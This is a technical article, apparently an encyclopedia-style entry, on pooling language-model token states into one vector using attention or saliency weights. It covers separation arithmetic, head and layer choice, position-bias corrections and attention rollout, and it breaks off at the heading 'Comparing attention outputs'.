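# Attention-Weighted and Saliency-Weighted Pooling of Token Representations

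## Pooling token states into one vector, and what makes a token carry a concept

Attention-weighted pooling and saliency-weighted pooling combine the vectors that a language model computes for a text into a single vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each one. Many methods in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models, need one vector for a whole passage. The simplest way to get one is to average the token vectors equally. Attention-weighted pooling instead gives more weight to tokens that receive much attention inside the model, while saliency-weighted pooling gives more weight to tokens with a high saliency score, which estimates how much a token influenced a chosen output. Both methods rest on the assumption that these tokens carry the concept under study, such as politeness or a negative opinion.

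In *PoolBench*, a benchmark of 19 pooling rules on three open models, Agarwal (2026) observes that published work on concept vectors typically uses one rule, most often the final token or the plain average, without testing others.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token. The vector for token i at a given layer is that token's hidden state, written h_i. GPT-2 Large, an older model, has 36 layers and hidden states of 1,280 numbers; newer models often use several thousand. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention step and a feed-forward network to the state it receives. Because the feed-forward network treats every token separately, information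 passes between tokens only through attention.

An attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight in the original design. Each head uses learned matrices to turn every token's state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for how well the two match. The head divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key vector, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

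Suppose a head with d_k = 4 processes the three tokens "Dull", "film" and ".", and the query of the full stop has dot products of 4, 2 and 0 with their keys. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (the first is e² / (e² + e + 1)). The head's output for the full stop is therefore 0.67 v_1 + 0.24 v_2 + 0.09 v_3, where v_1, v_2 and v_3 are the value vectors of the three tokens in order. Another learned matrix maps this output back to the width of the hidden state, and the layer adds the result to the state of the full stop. If the value vector of "Dull" holds information about a negative opinion, the state of the full stop now holds some of that information.

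In models that write text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that a token's update draws only on that token and earlier ones. The head sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the example, "Dull" can only attend to itself, with weight 1, and "film" divides its weight between "Dull" and itself. Many models begin every input with a fixed marker, the BOS token, whose state therefore cannot depend on the text. Agarwal found that a vector from the first token alone was no better than chance at separating passages with a concept from passages without it.

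### From many hidden states to one

A concept vector is a direction in the space of hidden states that represents a human-understandable property. The simplest way to get one is DiffMean, which subtracts the mean vector of negative examples from the mean vector of positive examples. The weights of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model, also define a direction. In both cases, the dot product of a hidden state with the direction v is a concept score, and a higher score means more of the concept.

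Labels are the reason why pooling comes in. Somebody has usually judged that a whole review is negative, and nobody has judged its 400 tokens one by one. Passages also differ in length, whereas a probe needs an input of fixed size. Pooling meets both needs with a weighted sum:

z = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + … + w_T h_T, where every w_i ≥ 0 and w_1 + w_2 + … + w_T = 1.

Here T is the number of tokens and z is the pooled vector. Uniform averaging, also called mean pooling, sets every weight to 1/T. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) builds a hate speech vector by averaging the last-layer states of all tokens in each hateful Wikipedia comment, then averaging over the comments. Last-token pooling sets w_T = 1 and all other weights to 0. *From Concepts to Components* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2025) describes the last token as the typical choice for a difference-in-means vector. The argument for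 this choice is that the last token's state can draw on all the tokens before it.

Because the sum is linear, the concept score of the pooled vector, v · z, equals the weighted average of the tokens' concept scores, w_1 (v · h_1) + … + w_T (v · h_T). A weighting scheme therefore helps a fixed concept vector exactly to the extent that it favours tokens whose scores separate positive from negative passages.

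The name "max pooling" covers two different operations. One sets each dimension of z to the largest value in that dimension among all the h_i, so the result need not resemble any token. For example, two tokens with states (3, −1) and (−1, 3) give the pooled vector (3, 3), which scores 6 along the direction (1, 1), although each token scores only 2. No set of token weights that sum to 1 produces this vector. The other operation computes a concept score for every token and keeps the highest, which puts all the weight on one token that depends on the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts and controlling model output, uses this second operation.

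*AxBench* also shows that a method trained on individual tokens can still need pooling later. Wu and colleagues compute DiffMean over individual tokens and train their probe by giving every token its passage's label, so a comma in a positive passage counts as a positive example. At test time they need one score per passage, so they take the maximum over the token scores. Averaging over tokens also gives longer passages more weight in DiffMean. If the only two positive passages have 10 and 90 tokens, the longer one gets nine tenths of the weight in the positive mean, whereas pooling each passage first would weight them equally.

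Each rule has a known weakness. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, point out that uniform averaging dilutes a signal present in only a few tokens, and that taking the maximum of each dimension is sensitive to outliers. Their experiments on financial texts also suggest that the right rule depends on the purpose. Last-token pooling did best at deciding whether a single sentence was about the environment. They then assembled ten-sentence paragraphs, with zero to ten sentences about the environment, and measured how well a probe's score tracked that number. On Gemma-4-31B-it, the rank correlation was 0.93 with uniform averaging and 0.80 with the last token. The paragraphs were artificial, made by joining sentences with a space, but the result makes sense because an average over all tokens grows with the amount of relevant text, while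 a single token's state need not.

Tests of a pooled vector often use AUROC and steering. AUROC measures how well the concept can be detected from the hidden states. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's behaviour, by adding a multiple of the concept vector to the hidden states while the model generates text (h_i + αv) and checking whether the output then contains more of the concept.

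### Three senses of "concept-bearing"

The claim that attention or saliency finds the tokens that carry a concept is ambiguous, because a token can carry a concept in three senses.

- Annotated: people mark the token, or the phrase around it, as expressing the concept.
- Decodable: the token's hidden state reveals the concept, for example through a high concept score.
- Causal: removing the token, or overwriting its hidden state, changes the model's output.

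In the one-line film review "The film was dull.", a human annotator would mark only "dull". Because attention is causal, the states of "The", "film" and "was" are the same at every layer as in "The film was superb.", so the verdict cannot be decoded from them. The full stop comes after the adjective, so its state may contain information about the negative verdict, although a full stop expresses no verdict itself. If that information reaches later tokens through the full stop, overwriting its state will change the model's answer. If it reaches them directly from "dull", overwriting the full stop's state will have no effect, even if the verdict can be decoded from it.

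Real models sometimes behave like this. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by an invitation and a question about how one of them feels. They measured the gap between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous". Then they replaced the value vectors at selected tokens with those from a story with the opposite preferences, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not compensate by shifting its attention. Replacing the whole preference phrases, including the commas, reduced the gap by 75%. Replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing all the words and leaving the commas alone (38%).

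When Tigges and colleagues inserted irrelevant text after each preference, the effect of the full stops grew relative to that of the preceding phrases. The ratio rose from 0.29 with no inserted text to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens.

Those stories follow a template, so the test on natural text is stronger evidence. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank contains 10,662 one-sentence film reviews in which people have labelled the sentiment of every phrase. The researchers took reviews that had at least one comma and that the model classified correctly, and removed the component of the hidden states along a sentiment direction. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% when they removed it at every token. Removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%, nearly half of the full drop, although no annotator would pick commas as carrying sentiment. When they used random directions instead, the results changed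 by less than 1%.

It is much less clear how far this extends to other models and tasks. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions about simple facts and rules, then set hidden states to zero either at the full stops and question marks or everywhere else. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of twelve layers. This held in one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and in none in Gemma. Part of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which is the final token of the prompt in the paper's example, so its position may matter as much as its being punctuation. To avoid that problem, a second experiment replaced the state of the first full stop with one from a different text, where it followed another sentence ("Ben is purple"). The models were then asked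 about that other sentence. The DeepSeek model gave the answer that fits it about 60% of the time when the state was replaced at layer 4, against about 20% at other layers. The replacement had little effect on Gemma's answers.

The causal sense also requires specifying exactly what is removed. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input consistently lowers performance on one benchmark of domain knowledge and one of long-context tasks. This fits the idea that such tokens store context, but deletion also changes the text itself and every later state. Overwriting a hidden state at a middle layer is a narrower change, because it leaves intact any information that other tokens have already received from that position in earlier layers. A word can therefore be indispensable to the text even if overwriting its state in a late layer has little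 effect.

The information that can be decoded from a token's state also depends on the layer. Tigges and colleagues examined 27 phrases with negation, such as "You never fail", in GPT-2 Small. In the first layer, the state of "fail" had a negative sentiment score. By the tenth layer, the score at the negated word had flipped in 96% of cases when they used one of the methods for finding the sentiment direction. A method that picks out "fail" has therefore found a word that people would call negative in isolation, but whose hidden state represents opposite sentiments early and late in the model.

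Whether the weights locate the concept and whether the pooled vector works better than a uniform average of the same hidden states need separate tests. The first test has to specify one of the three senses and compare the weights with human marks, token-level concept scores or the effects of interventions. Weights concentrated on a full stop don't match human annotations, but they may still produce an excellent vector. Even when the weights fall on "dull", they may miss a later hidden state that separates good reviews from bad ones more cleanly. The second test must also specify how performance is measured, since Agarwal found that attention-weighted pooling was among the strongest rules for detection but had a steering effect close to zero on two of the three models.

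## When unequal weights beat a plain average

A plain average dilutes a concept that only a few tokens carry, but it also cancels much of the random variation between tokens. Unequal weights can reduce the dilution, though they cancel less of the variation. A simple model shows which effect is larger.

### The separation formula

Take a fixed concept vector v. Suppose that in passages without the concept, each token's concept score is independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation s. In passages with the concept, k of the T tokens score d higher on average. The weights do not depend on the noise.

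Let m be the total weight on the k concept tokens. The concept then raises the average pooled score by d × m. The noise in the pooled score has variance s² (w_1² + … + w_T²), because the variances of independent terms add up and a weight w_i multiplies the variance of its term by w_i². The effective number of tokens, n, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals T for uniform weights and 1 when a single token has all the weight. The pooled noise therefore has standard deviation s/√n, and dividing the shift by it gives

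separation = (d/s) × m × √n.

A separation of 1 means positive passages score, on average, one standard deviation above negative ones. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

Suppose a passage has T = 400 tokens, k = 4 of them carry the concept, and the shift is as large as the noise (d/s = 1). The results below are calculated for illustration, not measured from a model.

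| Weights | m | n | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.010 | 400 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| All weight on the four concept tokens | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| Concept tokens weighted five times the others | 0.048 | 349 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Half the weight on one irrelevant, varying token | 0.0050 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Half the weight on a token that is the same in every passage | 0.0050 | 1,596 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

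The steps are as follows.

- Uniform: m = 4/400 = 0.01 and √n = √400 = 20, so the separation is 0.01 × 20 = 0.20.
- Perfect weights: each concept token gets 1/4, the squared weights sum to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and n = 4. The separation is 1 × √4 = 2.0.
- Five times the others: the weights are in the ratio 5 to 1, with a total of 4 × 5 + 396 = 416 shares. Thus m = 20/416 = 0.048. The squared weights sum to (4 × 25 + 396)/416², so n = 349, and 0.048 × 18.7 = 0.90.
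- Half on an irrelevant token: the other 399 tokens get 0.5/399 = 0.00125 each, so m = 0.0050. The large weight alone adds 0.25 to the sum of squares and all the others together add 0.0006, so n is about 4. The separation is 0.0050 × 2 = 0.01.
- Half on a constant token: this token adds the same amount to every pooled score, positive or negative, and therefore no noise. Only the other 399 weights count towards n, which is 1/(399 × 0.00125²) = 1,596. The separation is 0.0050 × 39.9 = 0.20.

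Concentrating the weight on the wrong token does much more harm than weighting all tokens equally, unless that token never changes. The effective number of tokens alone can't distinguish these two cases, because it is about 4 in both when all the weights are counted.

The constant token is harmless only if its weight is constant too. Its state can be extreme. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) reports that the first token of a text has a hidden state ten to a hundred times longer than those of ordinary tokens. Suppose its concept score lies 10s away from the average of the others, and its weight varies between passages with a standard deviation of 0.01. This variation adds noise of 0.1s to the pooled score, four times as much as all the other tokens together, and the separation falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

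### Sparse and diffuse concepts

With equal shifts, the best weights are 1/k on each concept token, which give a separation of (d/s) × √k. Uniform weights give (d/s) × k/√T. Weighting can therefore improve the separation by at most a factor of √(T/k).

A concept is sparse if it shifts only a small share of the tokens, and diffuse if it shifts most of them. The sparse concept in the example shifts 4 of the 400 tokens, so unequal weights can improve on uniform weights by at most a factor of √(400/4) = 10. For a diffuse concept that shifts 360 tokens, the maximum improvement is about 5%, even if each shift is small. With d/s = 0.1, for example, uniform weights reach 1.80 out of a maximum of 1.90.

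Weights between these extremes beat uniform averaging only if they give the concept tokens more than √(T/n) times their uniform share. For example, a scheme with an effective number of n = 100 tokens out of T = 400 must double the weight on the concept tokens to match uniform averaging. Weights that are uneven for reasons unrelated to the concept make the result worse.

In Agarwal's benchmark, where most passages have 300 to 500 tokens, hedging, causation and contrast depend on particular words, such as causal connectives, while academic tone seems spread across the passage. The negative examples for the first three concepts are the same passages with those words removed or replaced, so most of the text is identical. For academic tone, the positives are scientific abstracts and the negatives are Reddit posts. These also differ in subject matter and vocabulary, so almost any token can help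 tell them apart. Academic tone may therefore seem spread out partly because of the choice of texts.

For a sparse concept, unequal weights can increase the separation by a large factor, but the result may still be too small to be useful. If d/s were 0.1 in the worked example, even perfect weights would give a separation of only 0.2. This may be why Agarwal's five hardest concepts, which all depend on markers, showed no useful signal under any pooling rule.

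The perfect weights in the example also assume that the positions of the concept tokens are known. About 63 of the 396 other tokens will score higher than the average concept token by chance, since 16% of normally distributed values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean. Weights computed from the same noisy scores would mostly fall on the wrong tokens. Good weights need another source of information, such as the wording of the passage or other directions in the hidden states.

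Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove how strong a signal must be for a model to find the tokens that contain it. Their setting is almost the same as the one above: positive examples contain a fixed signal vector in a few randomly placed tokens, and every token has independent noise. With uniform weights, the separation formula gives their signal-to-noise ratio for averaging, θR/√L, where θ is the signal strength, R the number of tokens with the signal and L the length. If R stays fixed as texts get longer, a classifier on the average needs a signal that grows like √L to avoid errors. A classifier that weights tokens with a softmax can succeed once the signal exceeds √(2 log L), roughly the largest value to expect among L noise terms.

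At 400 tokens, √L is 20 and √(2 log L) is 3.5. At 40,000, they are 200 and 4.6. The results hold in the limit of very long texts, so these numbers show how the requirements grow and are not exact thresholds. The softmax is also essential. When Barnfield and colleagues replace it with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, the required signal again grows like √L. Such a function limits how much a single token can count, whereas a softmax can let one token outweigh all the others combined.

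In real data, a concept shifts the scores of some tokens more than others. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared the concept scores of tokens inside labelled regions with those of tokens from examples without the concept. In an image dataset, where each token is an image patch, at most about 40% of the tokens inside the regions scored above the 98th percentile of the comparison tokens. If all tokens inside the regions shifted equally and the noise were normal, this would correspond to a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Instead, the scores had a long upper tail, with a few tokens standing out clearly and many indistinguishable from tokens without the concept.

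Weighting helps more when the shift is distributed unevenly like this. With unequal shifts and equal noise, the best weights are proportional to each token's shift, and the maximum separation is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, divided by s. Suppose one of the four concept tokens has a shift of 4s and the other three have none. The total shift is unchanged, so uniform averaging still gives a separation of 0.20, but the maximum rises from 2.0 to 4.0. A scheme that weights every token in an annotated phrase equally would reach only 2.0.

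### Correlated tokens

The formula assumes independent noise, but the hidden states in a passage share a topic, a style and much of their context. Suppose that the noise in any two tokens of a passage has correlation ρ. The formula becomes

separation = (d/s) × m / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Even a correlation of 0.05 cuts the separation for uniform weights from 0.20 to 0.04, because 400 tokens then cancel only as much noise as 19 independent ones. The separation for perfect weights falls only from 2.0 to 1.9, so their advantage over uniform weights grows from a factor of 10 to about 43. Correlation also makes bad weights do less harm relative to uniform weights. Putting half the weight on an irrelevant token still gives a separation of about 0.01, but this is now a fifth of the uniform result instead of a twentieth.

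Correlation that fades with distance can leave the advantage of perfect weights close to the original factor of 10. If neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.5 and each further step halves it, uniform weights give 0.12. Perfect weights give 1.4 if the four concept tokens are adjacent, which is 12 times as much. The advantage therefore depends on whether the correlation is local or extends across the whole passage.

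Cagnetta and Acevedo found both kinds in five language models with 160 million to 9 billion parameters. They took 500 texts from a corpus, subtracted the average state at each position, and compared the last token's state with the states of earlier tokens. In the shallowest layers, the similarity disappeared within a few tokens. It was larger in deeper layers, and in the deepest ones it levelled off above zero across the whole text.

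This constant part comes from an offset that all tokens of a text share. It remained when the researchers shuffled the tokens within each text and vanished when they subtracted each text's mean state. Averaging over more tokens doesn't remove the offset, because uniform averaging returns the mean state, which includes it. Whether the offset counts as noise depends on the concept being detected. A text's topic may be part of the offset, which would help in detecting topics but interfere with finding four hedging words.

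Attention can create shared noise even where the input has none. Before a small model was trained on an artificial language, the correlation between its token states was 0.013 in the first layer and 0.066 in the fourth, regardless of the distance between them. Its attention weights were nearly equal, so every state received an average of many of the same earlier tokens. Training removed most of this correlation.

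Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured how much of a token's state can be reconstructed from the states before it. A weighted combination of the 500 preceding states explained up to 80% of the variance. This does not imply a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, because even 500 random vectors would explain 20% of the variance in a space of 2,500 dimensions. They also found that the correlations change with position and that later states vary along more dimensions. The shift and the noise may therefore both depend on a token's position, which can justify unequal weights even for a diffuse concept.

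All these measurements concern whole hidden states, but the formula needs the correlation of scores along one concept vector, which may be higher or lower. That correlation is easy to estimate for a given vector by taking passages without the concept and dividing the variance of single-token scores by the variance of the passage averages. The ratio is about T for independent tokens and would be 19 in the example with a correlation of 0.05.

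### Trained probes and the spread of a concept

So far the direction v has been fixed, as it is when DiffMean supplies it. Training a probe on pooled vectors can find a direction that avoids some of the noise. Suppose a passage's topic adds the same random amount to its scores along the concept vector and along a second direction that the concept does not affect. Subtracting the second score from the first cancels the topic's effect and leaves the concept's. In the example with a correlation of 0.05, this would bring uniform averaging back from 0.04 to about 0.2.

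However, the probe can't recover the signal lost to dilution. Even when Barnfield and colleagues let their classifier use the best possible direction, uniform averaging needs a signal that grows like √L, because their noise is equally strong in every direction and independent between tokens. A real probe must also use limited data to learn which directions to avoid. Agarwal's probes have at most 1,400 training passages per concept and hidden states with thousands of dimensions, so they can easily fit accidental patterns.

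The number of concept tokens is also less certain than the example suggests, because attention copies information from the concept words into later states. When Goldberg and colleagues collected tokens without the concept, they excluded all examples containing it, since tokens outside the labelled region might also have carried the concept.

Cagnetta and Acevedo observed this spread directly in the artificial language because they knew the hidden variables behind each text. In the third layer of their trained model, a variable that governed the first eight tokens explained at most 1% of the variance of each of the first seven states. It explained 83% at the eighth token, 71% at the ninth and 42% at the tenth, and had almost disappeared by the sixteenth. A reader who marked this variable's eight tokens would miss most of the states from which it can be decoded.

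In natural text, the typical spread seems to be shorter. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and counted how many consecutive tokens each feature stayed active for. In Gemma 2 2B, the average run for the 1,000 most active features rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. Shuffling the tokens reduced the average to between 1.1 and 1.3, so the increase depends on word order. Some features lasted for tens of tokens, and the spread matters most for these.

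Weighting helps less when a concept's effect spreads to later tokens. Suppose that, in the original example with independent noise, the four concept words also shift the scores of the next 40 tokens by 0.2s each. The total shift triples, so uniform averaging improves from 0.20 to 0.60. The best weights, again proportional to the shifts, give 2.4, so their advantage falls from a factor of 10 to about 4. If the four words end the passage, however, there are no later tokens to shift, and the advantage stays at 10.

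## Turning a model's attention into one weight per token

Attention may help locate the concept tokens, and using it takes little extra compute because the model already calculates it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, produces 1,024 attention matrices for every input. For a passage of 400 tokens, each matrix has 80,200 weights from a token to itself or an earlier token. Reducing these 82 million weights to one per token requires choosing which tokens' attention to use, which layer and heads to take it from, and how to normalise the result.

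### Whose attention to read

Let A_{t,i} be the attention weight that token t gives to token i in one head. Row t of the matrix holds the weights that token t gives out, and these sum to 1. Column i holds the weights that token i receives. Attention received is the sum of column i, averaged over the H heads of a layer:

a_i = (1/H) × Σ_g (A^g_{i,i} + A^g_{i+1,i} + … + A^g_{T,i}), where g runs over the heads.

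The sum starts at token i because earlier tokens cannot attend to it. Each of the T rows of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the a_i sum to T, and dividing them by T gives pooling weights. The attention-weighted rule in Agarwal's benchmark is of this kind.

In the earlier example, the full stop gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to "Dull", "film" and itself. "Dull" gives all its attention to itself. If "film" gives 0.6 to "Dull" and 0.4 to itself, then "Dull" receives a total of 1 + 0.6 + 0.67 = 2.27, "film" receives 0.64 and the full stop receives 0.09. Dividing these totals by 3 gives weights of 0.76, 0.21 and 0.03.

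Another option is to use only the last token's row, which would give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The last token is the only one that can attend to the whole passage, and its row already sums to 1. However, the weights then depend on a single token and on which information is useful for predicting the next word at that point. Encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to the whole text, often have a classification token whose final state feeds a classifier, so that token's attention is a natural choice. In a causal model, a marker at the start of the text can attend only to itself, so its attention is useless for pooling.

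A fourth option is to put a question after the passage and use the attention that the question's tokens give to the passage. In a causal model, the question can't change the hidden states of the passage before it, so it supplies weights without altering the vectors to be pooled. The formula in *Re³Rank* (2026), a method for ranking documents, covers this case. For any set of reading positions, it adds up the attention that each position gives to a span of text, then averages over the positions.

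### Which layer

Each layer's attention operates on the states that enter that layer. If we pool the states that leave layer 16, the attention in layer 17 shows how the model uses them, while the attention in layer 16 helped produce them.

The choice of layer can change the result greatly. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between this change and the classification token's attention was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. They attribute this to deeper states mixing information from many tokens, so that attention to a position no longer means attention to the word there.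 This mixing is less of a problem for pooling than for explaining a prediction, because pooling uses the mixed states themselves.

Agarwal extracted states at three layers per model and selected the layer where uniform averaging had the highest average AUROC. This prevents the choice of layer from favouring the winning rule, but attention-weighted pooling had to use a layer selected for a different rule. Agarwal reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between the results at different layers. But these correlations cover all combinations of concept and rule, and the large differences between easy and hard concepts would keep them high even if the rules ranked differently at different layers.

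### Which heads

Averaging over heads can hide the few that respond to a concept. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SACE*, measured the attention from the image to each word of a 12-token prompt in the first generation step of a text-to-image model. The word "nude", the concept they wanted to remove from the model, received 0.045 on average over 1,120 heads (40 layers with 28 heads each), but up to 0.8 in specialised heads.

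If attention were divided evenly among 12 tokens, each would get 0.083, so the average of 0.045 makes the concept word look less important than a typical token. At most 63 of the 1,120 heads can have given it a weight of 0.8, because 63 × 0.8 / 1,120 already equals 0.045. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining attention to sinks such as the end marker, which attract attention regardless of the prompt. Their figures come from a single prompt, and they don't report how many heads were specialised.

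One alternative is to take the largest weight over all heads. Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Follow-up Attention*, when they compared the attention of code-writing models with programmers' eye movements. The maximum preserves strong signals that appear in only a few heads, but also any large weight that a single head puts on an irrelevant token.

Labelled examples allow a more careful selection of heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, used questions whose relevant passages were known. They scored each head by summing the attention from each question token to the relevant passages, then averaging over question tokens and examples. They kept the 16 highest-scoring heads, between 1% and 2% of the total. They then ranked new passages by the attention each received from the question, averaged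 over these heads.

They compared this selection with three others on LongMemEval, a test with long chat histories. Recall is the percentage of relevant pieces that the method ranked near the top. The copying heads attend to a token in the text while the model copies it into its answer.

| Heads used | Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | Recall, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
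| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 heads selected by attention to relevant text | 85.6 | 83.2 |

Selecting the heads took only 70 examples, which the researchers left out of the test. The selection also carried over to the different task of checking claims about books, where recall with Llama-3.1-8B was 93.7%, compared with 89.9% for a method that uses all heads. When the researchers repeated the selection on three separate sets of 128 questions, any two sets shared at least 50 of their top 64 heads.

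Switching off the top 32 selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B made it fail almost completely at finding a fact hidden in a long text. Switching off the top 32 copying heads did much less damage.

Several methods from 2026 select heads in the same way. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) selects 16 heads in Qwen3-4B using 1,000 questions about stories, and *DySCO* (2026) keeps the top 1–2% of heads to help models use long texts. All of these methods look for text relevant to a question. Heads that do this well may not respond to hedging or politeness, so choosing heads for concept pooling would require passages with the concept phrases marked. The results still show that averaging over all heads can be far worse than the best result available from a model's attention, and that using 16 randomly chosen heads is even worse.

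### Correcting for position

Attention received favours early tokens even when the model has no preference among them. Suppose every token divides its attention evenly among all the tokens it can see. Token t sees t tokens, including itself, and gives each of them 1/t. Token i therefore receives

a_i = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/T.

The table shows the result for a 400-token passage. The last column is the attention token i receives divided by T − i + 1, the number of tokens that can attend to it.

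| Token | Attention received | Tokens that can see it | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.57 | 400 | 0.0164 |
| 2 | 5.57 | 399 | 0.0140 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 201 | 0.0035 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |

Token 2 gets more than 2,000 times the weight of token 400, and the first half of the passage gets 85% of the total. The effective number of tokens falls from 400 to 202. In the earlier example with four concept tokens and independent noise, uniform averaging gave a separation of 0.20. The position-biased weights give 0.71 if the concept tokens are at positions 2 to 5, 0.10 if they are in the middle and 0.001 if they are the last four. Attention weights could therefore look informative for a concept that tends to appear early in a passage when they only reflect position.

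The last column corresponds to a correction that Paltenghi and colleagues use. They average attention over all layers and heads, then take the mean of each column of the resulting matrix, leaving out the zeros that the causal mask produces. Late tokens then no longer lose weight because few tokens can attend to them. However, token 2 still gets 5.6 times the weight of token 400, because early tokens divide their attention among fewer tokens. In the eye-tracking comparison, the best of three models had a correlation of only 0.23 with the time programmers spent looking at each part of the code.

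Multiplying each row t by t before averaging the columns removes the rest of the bias. Even attention then gives every token a score of 1, and a score of 2 means that a token received twice its even share. For causal models, Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising by what each token can attend to, though they don't give a formula. With either correction, scores near the end still depend on very few weights, and the score of token 400 depends only on its attention to itself.

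Using only the attention from the last token, or from a question placed at the end, avoids the problem that some tokens can be attended to by more tokens than others, but that attention can still favour certain positions. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by running the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting the resulting scores. This largely cancels the attention that a passage receives regardless of the question. The same subtraction could be applied to each token for pooling, with negative results set to zero.

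### Attention rollout

Instead of choosing one layer, attention rollout combines them. Abnar and Zuidema designed it to estimate how much of each input token has reached a given state higher up in the model. They first average the attention matrices of each layer over its heads. To account for the part of each state that passes through a layer unchanged, they mix each attention matrix A equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

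M = 0.5 A + 0.5 I.

The rollout after L layers is the matrix product M_L × … × M_2 × M_1. Each entry is the total weight of all paths from an input token to a final state, where a path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

This example uses "Dull film ." again, with two layers. The weights are invented, and each triple gives the weights for "Dull", "film" and the full stop, in that order.

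| Reading token | Attention weights | After mixing with I |
|---|---|---|
| "Dull", layer 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| "film", layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 |
| Full stop, layer 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
| Full stop, layer 2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.4, 0.55 |

Three paths lead from "Dull" to the full stop's final state:

- directly in layer 2: 1 × 0.05 = 0.05
- through "film": 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
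- through the full stop's own state after layer 1: 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055

Together they give 0.265. The same calculation gives 0.295 for "film" and 0.44 for the full stop. In layer 2 alone, the full stop gives "film" eight times as much attention as "Dull". Rollout gives the two words nearly equal weights because the state of "film" already contains much of "Dull". The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of each state passes through unchanged. Without the mixing step, "Dull" would get 0.76.

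In the verb experiment, rollout over all six layers had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of replacing tokens, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. But the first layer's attention alone reached 0.69, so rollout barely improved on the best single layer. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a larger model on film reviews, where they compared the weights with input gradients, a saliency score. The correlations were all low, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for the last layer's attention.

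They also proposed attention flow, which treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much can flow from a token to a state. It did about as well as rollout at the last layer, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, left it out of their experiments for this reason. They also criticised the original evaluation for lacking a benchmark that determined a token's relevance independently of the model.

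Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that a causal mask would bias both methods towards early tokens. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that in a model made only of causal attention layers, the product of the attention matrices puts almost all the weight on the first token as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, while every other token passes some weight to earlier tokens in each layer.

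Mixing with the identity matrix slows this process but does not stop it. If the second token divides its attention evenly between itself and the first, it keeps 0.75 of its rollout weight per layer. After 32 layers, 0.75³² ≈ 0.0001 remains, and the first token has the rest. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large modern transformers do not show this collapse and proposes a theory that tracks how much of each state passes through the layers unchanged. Rollout can therefore assign nearly all the weight to the first token in a model that still uses the rest of the text.

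For pooling, the rollout product should also start at the layer after the one that supplies the hidden states. A rollout from the input estimates how much each input token contributed, but pooling averages hidden states from a later layer, which already mix information across tokens.

### Comparing attention outputs

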